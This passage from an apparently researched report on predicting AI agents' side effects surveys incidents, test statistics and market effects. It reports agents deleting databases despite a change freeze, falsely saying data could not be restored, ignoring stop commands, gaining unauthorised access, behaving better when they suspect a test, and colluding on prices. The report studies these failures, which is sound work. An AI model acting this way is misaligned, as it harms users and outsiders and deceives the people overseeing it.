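According to *Be Considerate* (2021), Turner and others later made the method work beyond tiny grids, in a more complicated simulated world called SafeLife, using a single other goal that a program derived automatically. The method is harder to apply to language-model agents because the penalty requires an estimate of how well the agent could achieve each other goal after each possible action, and nobody has such estimates for an agent with a web browser and a company's files. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers who work on language-model agents have mostly tested finished agents for side effects, whereas the earlier work built a penalty into the training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the estimates with scores from other models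 or simple rules, and adjusts the penalty's weight as failures occur.

A more common approach is to check whether an action can be undone, and to stop the agent if it can't. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action completely: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the user or agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Because of the third condition, deleting a public message doesn't completely undo posting it. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools on five levels, with 333 at the safest level, which covers tools that only read, and 115 at the most dangerous.

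Making these ratings also takes foresight, and people may disagree about them. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings with an AI's help, only 75 matched the original draft, and 67 came out more severe. The two also tested how well recovery works after someone else has edited the same file. Restoring a saved copy removed both the agent's change and the colleague's later work. Merging the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. So a deletion that is reversible at first may stop being reversible once someone else edits the file.

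### Incidents and what was known before them

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the disk-space problem with real products in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. One file looked old but held the only copy of a company's passwords. Three of the four agents deleted it. The check for whether the agent had removed the rubbish still passed.

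In July 2025 the same kind of side effect occurred outside a laboratory. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and runs software from plain-language requests. By his own account, he had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records according to Qu and colleagues, and then told him incorrectly that the data could not be restored. The freeze was stated only in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to write to live data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, a precaution software firms had taken long before agents existed.

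This kind of effect was already well known. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* recounts an earlier experiment, ToolEmu, in which even the safest agent made harmful mistakes with imitation tools 23.9 percent of the time. An engineer could also have identified the conditions by listing the commands that the agent's permissions allowed. But nobody outside Replit could have known the rate. Such accidents continued after a year of publicity. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent from Cursor, another coding tool, erased the live database of a company called PocketOS and its backup, which was on the same storage volume.

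OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, failed differently. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked it to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. Yue said it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger and did not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The software shortened the conversation to make room and lost the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails and ignored messages telling it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer and ended the program.

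A summary necessarily leaves things out, so anyone who knew that the software summarized long conversations could have predicted this kind of failure and the main condition for it. Tests with the small inbox could not have revealed the problem, however many the agent passed, but a test with an inbox of realistic size might well have done so.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models, misinformed about their surroundings, gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The prompts did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise, and falsely stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic found that the models also tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and to keep pursuing the task when this could cause harm. It had described milder forms of both behaviours before, and its earlier risk report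 on Claude Mythos Preview had noted a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about this kind of failure but not how severe it could get, and its tests before release had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

The October report covered smaller actions on real websites, including the false police tip. The instructions behind the tip, like a rule about vases, covered only what they listed. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude models also exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on data that the owners charged for. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

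*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rates nearly 60 percent of the coding-agent incidents it examined as high or critical in severity, but reported incidents are a skewed sample, so they don't show how common such failures are.

### What a clean test record proves

To learn the rate, a deployer can run the agent many times and count. Often the count is zero, which is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

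(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. After 10,000 clean runs the limit is 0.0003, so the agent might still fail about 300 times in a million runs. The deployer would need 3 million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million. A single failure among the n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

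The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But an agent that deletes something important once in 100,000 runs, on average, has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 10,000 test runs without doing so. Over a million runs at work, it will almost certainly delete something important, probably around ten times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that events too unlikely to show up in testing will occur regularly at the scale at which people now use these models.

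The rule also requires the runs to be independent. If a deployer repeats 100 tasks 100 times each, the deployer may learn little more about unfamiliar tasks from those 10,000 runs than from 100 runs. With 100 independent runs, the limit is 3 percent.

### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from tests with no failures by estimating how likely each test question is to get a bad answer. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a harmless answer 999 times and a bad one the next time. The researchers estimate the probability of a bad answer either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by asking the question repeatedly. They then look at how this probability rises among the questions most likely to get a bad answer.

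Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test questions have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance of getting a bad answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻³ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold step in rarity. It would be 2.25 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and about 1.7 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, which is a probability of 2 percent. The worst question in a deployment of 100,000 would therefore get a bad answer roughly once in every 50 tries, compared with about once in 1,000 for the worst of 1,000 test questions.

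Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest test results so that this pattern becomes linear, then fit a straight line to them. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record. The method assumes that the tail of the distribution has a particular shape, and a test set may be too small to show whether it does.

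The researchers checked their forecasts against larger sets of questions that they had held back. When they used only 900 requests for dangerous information to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 2 percent could mean a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 20 percent. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts fell within it. Still, their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for an alternative that fitted a standard curve to all the test results.

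Only part of this evidence concerns anything like an agent's actions. Jones and colleagues also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under different instructions, and the forecasts were again fairly accurate. They acknowledge that the model's answers may not match what it does in an open-ended task. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, and the questions in both came from the same source.

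*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method, suited to side effects that vary in size. The method splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, if one run in ten uses more than a certain amount of computing, one in ten of those uses more than a higher amount, and so on, six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The tester can study each step with a moderate number of runs by starting from cases that passed the previous one. The method produced estimates of extreme resource use for 12 models. It needs a measure of severity that rises by degrees, which may be hard to find when an agent either deletes the backups or doesn't.

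### Predicted and observed rates

The best comparison of predictions with what happened after release comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. The same language-model graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements and, after release, in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

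Predicted and observed rates mostly agreed to within a factor of two to five. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. Where a comparison was possible, it scored 92 percent, compared with 54 percent for a traditional set of difficult test questions.

But when Williams and colleagues predicted rates for GPT-5.4, their method was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It did better mainly where something had changed, which is when a deployer most needs a forecast. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They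 attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the real product.

Agents are harder to simulate than chats, because each action depends on files and websites that the previous actions have changed. According to Williams and colleagues, rebuilding all those surroundings may be impossible, but running an untested agent in the real ones could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Anthropic's false police tip was an example of such harm. As a compromise, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the original code and a record of past responses. A model asked to tell the imitated sessions from the real ones did no better than chance. The simulation was therefore realistic, at least to a model, but a correct forecast of an agent's failure rate would be more direct evidence.

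Like any other count, the method can also miss rare events. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to find rare failures without waiting for them to occur, and *PosteriorBench* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing these methods.

### When the job differs from the test

An overall failure rate is an average over the situations in the test, so it changes when the mix changes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 38.8 percent of ambiguous tasks and 8.4 percent of the others. Ambiguous tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark, so the overall rate was 15.2 percent. If only 5 percent of an office's requests were ambiguous, the same agents' overall rate would be about 10 percent. If half were, it would be nearly 24 percent. A deployer needs the rate for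 each condition to redo this calculation for its own office.

The rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet during a security exercise. It found three incidents across six runs, or about 4 runs in 100,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same incidents plus one it already knew about. That made seven runs, or between 1 and 2 in 100 million. Both rates are correct, but only the first helps estimate how often incidents happen when a security test is accidentally online.

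Small changes in a task's wording can greatly change how often an agent causes side effects. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pairs of tasks that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent never overstepped when the paragraph was included, but did so in 17.1 percent of runs when it was left out. Real users seldom write such a paragraph, so a tester who always included it would have predicted a rate of about zero, when those users would see the agent overstep in about one run in six.

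The surroundings can also change while the agent is working. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares tasks in a quiet simulated environment with the same tasks with hazards added. Across 16 models, the share of tasks completed correctly fell by 38.2 percentage points. This measures lost capability rather than side effects, but it suggests that results from quiet conditions may be poor predictors of results in hazardous ones.

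### Models that recognise a test

A test can fail to represent the job even if the task is the same, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9 percent of the records from every kind of traditional test, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. Often the format revealed that a record came from a test, for example when it included a request to save the answer under a standard file name. The model classified the simulated deployments, which began with real users' messages, as tests at rates close to that for real conversations.

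There is evidence that recognising a test can change an agent's behaviour. Upstox reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, an effect Anthropic called moderate. A failure rate measured in such a test would understate the rate in deployment.

A recognisable test can also overstate how often an agent causes harm. When Anthropic simulated the situation from its most serious incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. They might act differently if they believed it was real, so the true rate could be lower. However, Claude Mythos 5 had also called its environment simulated during the original incident, which was real. Anthropic doesn't know how far the 30 percent applies outside the simulation, and a deployer that knows its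 test is recognisable cannot simply adjust the rate upwards.

### Differences between models

Side effects are so much more common in some models than in others that one model's rate is a poor guide to another's. Among the 11 models in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the share of runs with an unauthorised change ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Knowing the developer doesn't help much, since Google's other model in the test, Gemini 3 Flash, had a rate of 12.4 percent. A model's success rate doesn't help much either. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal almost equally often, but they made unauthorised changes in 7.5 and 23.9 percent of runs.

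Deployers may not be able to pick the safest model from such figures, because the order may change on other tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compares the rankings of 12 models on four safety benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is no more than chance would produce. The benchmarks covered different dangers, so a model that refuses harmful requests may still mishandle files.

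The software around the model also affects how often an agent oversteps. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside several coding products and found that it overstepped in anywhere from 1.1 percent of runs in one product to 27.7 percent in another. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, had the lowest rate for every model they tried in more than one product.

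## Effects produced by market incentives

Owners have a good reason to fix an agent that deletes their database, but not to fix one that raises their profits by overcharging customers. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality if it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, though some exclude effects that work through prices. When the grocery chain and its rival let agents set their prices, shoppers pay more without having had any say in the decision.

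Externalities can also be good. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect that shopping agents could compare offers more easily and so make sellers compete harder. The resulting lower prices would also help shoppers without an agent.

### When high prices can last

Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same cost c, and every buyer goes to the cheapest. Each round, the sellers set their prices and the buyers buy one unit in total. If all sellers charge the same price p, each earns an average of (p − c)/n per round. A seller who charges one cent less gets all the buyers and earns almost p − c that round. Suppose the others respond by pricing at cost in every later round, so that nobody earns anything from then on.

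Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a seller values profits from later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this as the value today of a dollar earned next round.

Keeping the price: (p − c)/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (p − c) / (n(1 − δ))

Undercutting: p − c

Keeping the price is at least as good if 1 / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which gives

δ ≥ (n − 1)/n

With three sellers, a cost of 10 and a price of 15, total profit is 5 per round and each seller gets about 1.67. Sellers will keep the price only if the discount factor is at least 2/3. At 0.9, keeping the price is worth 16.7 in total, compared with 5 from undercutting. At 0.5, it is worth 3.3, so a seller would undercut.

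Prices can therefore stay high without any agreement, an outcome called tacit collusion. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Clark and Ershov (2023) conclude in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions.

The price cancels out of the condition, so a price of 11 can last as well as 15. So can a price of 10, which equals cost, because a seller gains nothing by charging more than rivals who all price at cost. Nearly all real firms meet the condition. If prices change daily, even a hundred sellers need a discount factor of only 0.99 per day, and a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99 cents to almost any business. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call this "an existence theory, not a selection theory", because it identifies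 the prices that could last but not the one that sellers will reach.

The theory is more useful for predicting how the speed of rivals' reactions affects prices. If rivals take k rounds to react, the undercutter keeps the whole market for k rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (n − 1)/n. Three sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 can sustain a high price if they react within three rounds, but not if they take four. Clark and Ershov point out that software detects and responds to price cuts faster than people do, so a seller gains less from cutting its price. The grocery chain could check this condition before launch by estimating how quickly its rivals can see and match its prices.

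### From trial and error to petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs would arrive at high prices by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation and corrects it by trial and error. Two programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each had set. They knew nothing about the market and could not communicate. They eventually earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a joint monopoly would have made over normal competition. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while before both gradually returned to the old level.

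The programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 rounds to settle at mid-range settings. That is more than a year and a half if they set prices once a minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. Critics could reasonably doubt that any firm would wait that long.

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the full study behind Clark and Ershov's article of the same name. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in at least two ways within four weeks, for example by reacting faster to rivals and changing prices more often. About a fifth of stations met this criterion. Because stations that buy software may differ from others anyway, the researchers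 estimated the software's effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

Adopting the software raised profit margins by about 15 percent on average, but margins did not rise at stations without a competitor. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose by almost 40 percent if all of them adopted the software and did not rise if only some did. This pattern is good evidence of weaker competition, since software that merely forecast demand better should have helped the isolated stations too. The size of the increases is less certain, because an earlier draft by Assad put the average at 9 percent and the increase in two-station markets where both adopted at 28 percent.

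Language models don't need long training to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 sellers compete for 300 rounds, with plain-English instructions to maximise long-run profit. The sellers could see each other's prices but not send messages, and their prices quickly settled above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. One told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The first led to clearly higher prices and near-monopoly profits. An owner choosing between the two versions would probably not expect the choice to affect what customers pay.

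To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Those agents then charged more, so similar sentences in the agents' own notes probably had the same effect. An August 2026 revision of the study reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

### Three sellers and ten rounds

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 kinds of group failure, including conformity to a majority. Its pricing experiment closely matches the worked example. Three sellers offer identical goods at a cost of 10, and all sales go to the lowest price. In each of ten rounds, every seller posted a price and could send the others a short, non-binding message. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the rounds or if the market price stayed at 15 or more.

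They ran each of three versions of the instructions five times. The last column is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated here from the counts.

| Instructions | Collusive runs | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the rules and the goal of maximising total profit | 1 of 5 | 0.5 to 72% |
| Also told to value long-term returns over short-term wins | 0 of 5 | 0 to 52% |
| Also given a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 | 15 to 95% |

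Huang and colleagues suggest that persona and strategy affect how often agents collude. That may be true, but the three ranges overlap widely. If the persona made no difference and three of the ten runs in the last two rows were going to be collusive anyway, all three would have fallen in the persona group about one time in 12. The results would also be odd if patience explained the collusion, because the sellers told to think long-term colluded least.

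If the sellers know which round is the last, standard theory predicts no collusion. Nobody can punish a price cut made in round ten, so everyone should undercut then. The threat of a price war in round ten therefore can't deter a price cut in round nine, because prices will collapse anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet four of the 15 runs were collusive. The sellers may not have reasoned that far, or may not have treated the tenth round as the end.

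The messages could also have helped the sellers collude. In theory, non-binding talk should not sustain collusion in a game with a known end, but in practice it may help sellers settle on a price. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of tacit collusion than that of Fish and colleagues, whose sellers communicated only through prices. It does show that off-the-shelf agents sometimes collude in a market where textbook theory rules out collusion.

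### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares theory with behaviour more systematically. It uses a model much like the one above to predict that collusion will weaken if one seller is less patient than the other, or if one seller has less information about its rival's past prices and so cannot reliably notice a price cut.

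They then tested sellers that ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. Two patient sellers kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level. Prices were 10 percent above that level when one seller was patient and the other short-sighted, and 7 percent above it when the sellers had unequal information. Both predictions were right about the direction of the effect, but the model behind them was not built to predict its size.

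Adding sellers gave a less clear-cut result. The discount factors here come from the formula above, which assumes identical products. The products in Keppo and colleagues' model are imperfect substitutes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

| Patient sellers | Discount factor required | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

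Collusion nearly disappeared with five sellers, as economists would expect. But prices were higher with three sellers than with two, which no one would have predicted from the formula. A difference in ability between the sellers hardly mattered. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the smaller one followed the larger one's lead, and prices settled 21 percent above the competitive level.

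When Calvano and colleagues made their programs less patient, the extra profit fell from over 80 percent of the maximum to 16 percent, as expected. When they reduced patience further, the extra profit rose slightly, contrary to theory. They believe this happened because the patience setting also changes how fast a Q-learning program updates its table, an effect that theories about rational sellers don't include.

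Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm connects a language model to its market can matter even more. Their agents that saw the full price history and set one price each round kept prices high when competing with each other. Prices drifted towards the competitive level when agents saw only a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices to use for the next 25 rounds. Someone who knew only the model and its instructions could not have predicted the outcome.

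Hadfield and Koh give a general reason to be cautious about applying economics to agents. Developers train agents to pursue objectives, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", and small differences from human behaviour can grow when many agents respond to one another.

It is also unclear how much a firm can reduce collusion by telling its agents not to collude. Huang and colleagues report that warnings were often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced them, but Keppo and colleagues found that their sellers did respond to such instructions. The two studies used different markets and models, so both may be right, and a deployer would have to test its own agents.

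### An alliance over cheap computing time

Agents can also harm others by shutting them out of a shared resource. Huang and colleagues had three agents, A, B and C, share one GPU, a chip used to run AI programs. Each agent had to complete a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of computing cost $30 an hour, and later hours cost $150. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the six-hour stage at the lower rate, and received $500 for finishing that stage. The four-hour stage would cost $600 at the higher rate, so an agent could afford it only during the cheaper hours.

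The agents queued in the order A, B, C. After finishing a stage, an agent went to the back of the queue and could move one other agent to the front.

Without that option, no agent could have finished. The three long stages would have used 18 cheap hours, leaving two hours, too few for a short stage. When promoting another agent was free, A and C tended to promote each other and ran in the order A, C, A, C. Both finished, using all 20 cheap hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4). B never ran, but in the plain queue it would have spent $180 and earned $500.

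A promoted C in four of six trials and never promoted B. Some of A's logs listed "Creating an ally" as the reason, and others included a note that the move would destabilise competitors at no cost.

The researchers then charged $80 for each promotion. A and C still helped each other once, which let A finish. A then had no reason to pay for another promotion, so C completed only its long stage. Huang and colleagues count fewer cases of monopolisation under the fee. B gained little, however, because the experiment's rules left only four cheap hours and B's first stage needed six.

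A designer who worked through these rules beforehand could have predicted the victim. After A's first stage, B was already next in line, so promoting B would change nothing, and A could usefully ally only with C. The designer would still have needed trials to learn how often A would form this alliance.

### When writing costs less than reading

Many software developers pay a reward, called a bug bounty, to anyone who reports a real security flaw. Writing a plausible report used to take hours, which discouraged people from sending in guesses. A language model can write one in minutes, but somebody still has to check whether the flaw exists.

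As an invented example, suppose a bounty is $500, a guess has a 1 percent chance of being right, and an agent can produce a report for $1. Each guess then earns an average profit of $4. If checking a report costs the developers $60, 100 guesses cost the senders $100 and the developers $6,000, plus the bounty for the one real flaw. If each report cost $50 to produce, nobody would send these guesses. The same arithmetic applies to job applications, insurance claims, and code that programmers produce with agents and their colleagues must review.

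This happened to curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that the project received seven submissions within sixteen hours in January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had already tried several remedies. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty that month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes its explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

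An economist would have predicted that removing the reward would reduce the number of worthless reports, and probably the number of reports overall. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), worthless reports were no longer a problem by April. But the total number of reports had risen to about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Between 15 and 16 percent of reports identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the flood of reports.

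The bounty may not be the main explanation for the improvement. The project also changed where it received reports, and Stenberg dates the improvement from its return to the reporting platform HackerOne in March. AI tools were improving at the same time. Even with better reports, the developers still had to check six or seven for every real vulnerability, and they received more than four times as many reports as in the years before 2025.

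A prediction for Google based on curl's recovery would have been wrong. In March 2026, Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). By October it had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the pause to invalid submissions that overwhelmed the reviewers. Google therefore knew the kind of effect and its direction about half a year before the pause.

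A refundable deposit might work better than closing it. In the invented example, if senders lost a $10 deposit when their report was wrong, a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right would lose money on average, while a report with an even chance would still gain about $245 on average. The deposit would also deter some honest people who can't spare the money or don't trust the reviewers.

### Which agents survive

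An agent with harmful effects can become common even if nobody sets out to build one. Firms keep the agents that earn them the most, and developers make more of what sells. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to its buyer also depends on which agents other firms have bought. They raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a developer sells agents that are good at keeping prices high when they interact with one another. Each firm could buy one simply because it is profitable, without any agreement with the others.

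Hadfield and Koh present this as a possibility for economists to study, and there is little direct evidence of it. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model sellers earned more than conventional learning programs, largely because they adapted faster. That gives firms a reason to switch, but it doesn't yet imply harm to shoppers, since some of those agents earned more by undercutting slower rivals. The advantage also mostly vanished against programs that could work out what every possible price would have earned.

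Stronger agents also tend to win in negotiation. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users. They expect agents to come under pressure to negotiate more and more often, much as share traders have competed on speed. Some of the extra computing this requires might help people reach agreements that suit them better, but people with weaker agents could fall further behind.

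The direction of selection is easier to predict than its speed. Suppose 10 of 100 firms use a sales agent that earns 10 percent more than the others because it makes promises the firm won't keep. If each type of agent spreads in proportion to its profits, the ratio of dishonest to honest agents grows by a factor of 1.1 every quarter, and the dishonest type reaches half the market after about six years. If firms copy whoever earned the most last quarter, the dishonest type could take over within months. If cheated customers stop coming back, it may never spread. A forecaster would need to know how firms choose their agents and how long customers remember being cheated.

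Markets correct some faults. Replit changed its product after the deletion of Lemkin's database, since customers will not keep paying for a tool that ruins their work. A supplier whose website crashes under price checks from another firm's agent has no such influence, because it didn't buy the agent. A deployer can therefore roughly predict which effects will last by asking whom each one harms. Faults that hurt the buyer are likely to shrink as products improve. Those that hurt only outsiders may persist until a law, a fee or public anger gives the buyer a reason to want them fixed.

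Hadfield and Koh also describe an extreme theoretical case by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers cannot perfectly tell ordinary machines from faster-multiplying ones, the faster ones take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. This result follows from the assumptions, but people who saw their consumption falling would have a strong reason to get better at telling the machines apart or to change the rules under which the machines multiply.

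## Effects that arise as people and organisations adapt to agents

The grocery chain's buyers lost the ability to judge an order even though the agent was working as intended. Effects like this arise because people who have an agent take on more work, check less of it, invent their own precautions and forget how to do the task by hand.

### The assumption that a machine replaces one step

Managers planning an automation often picture a job as a series of steps and expect that giving one step to a machine will leave the others unchanged. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better, and engineers used such lists to divide work between them. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the approach later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

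*Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) uses the term "substitution myth" for the mistaken assumption that a machine can be added without changing the work of the people around it. For example, a developer who receives a function from an agent has to read it to work out why each line is there, which they would already know if they had written it. The firm still calls this step "review", although it has become harder.

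### From a new capability to "human error"

In 2000, David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with machines, described a sequence of events that often follows when an organisation brings opaque technology into demanding work. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) applies this sequence to programming with AI. Allspaw constructed plausible examples, which illustrate the sequence but are not evidence that it happens.

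Agents first help developers, who get whole functions and tests from a short prompt. Other people then expect more from the developers. Woods considers it a general law that organisations use up any improvement by asking for more work, done faster or in more complex ways. He quotes a review of the Gulf War which found that when equipment was designed to ease the burden on its operators, commanders used it to demand more of them.

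Agents also bring new complexity. Generated code may misuse a library in a subtle way, or handle errors in a way that looks right but isn't. Developers are still responsible for the result, so they work out their own precautions. In Allspaw's example, they never trust the agent with changes to the login system, and they check that every imported package exists. Developers keep such rules in their heads or in personal prompts, so managers don't see them and the team just looks faster. Managers come to expect the higher output, and developers start to skim the generated code.

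Eventually a problem comes up that the private rules don't cover, such as a fault that appears only under heavy load, or a malicious package whose name closely resembles that of a real one. People who never saw the extra reading or the private rules then conclude that the developer "should have caught that in code review". The firm may respond by telling everyone to review more carefully without giving them less to review.

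Woods writes that failures break through "occasionally". Neither he nor Allspaw estimates how often, or how long it takes.

### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a related problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore handles the hardest cases without the routine practice that would help with them. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner when something goes wrong.

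Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have that time. Watching the machine is a poor substitute, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

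The loss of skill may take years to show. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. The same problem appears in one of Allspaw's constructed examples, where experienced engineers cross-check an agent's diagnosis of a system failure, but newcomers who have always had the agent rely on its answer.

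Some evidence suggests that programmers' experience affects whether AI makes them more productive. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in which less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced ones for 27 percent, but only the experienced group became more productive. The study does not show that using AI prevents beginners from learning.

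Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. The grocery chain could have its buyers place orders without the agent one day a week. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems.

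### Six hundred decisions and one reviewer

Suppose an insurer's staff used to settle 100 claims a day, and one reviewer carefully checked every one. Agents now settle 600 a day. In both cases 2 percent of the decisions are wrong, and a careful check catches 90 percent of the errors. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Errors per day | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
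| 100 decisions, all checked carefully | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 600 decisions, a random 100 checked carefully | 12 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| 600 decisions, all skimmed, with 20% of errors caught | 12 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 600 decisions, the 100 riskiest checked carefully, if they contain half the errors | 12 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 600 decisions, six careful reviewers | 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 |

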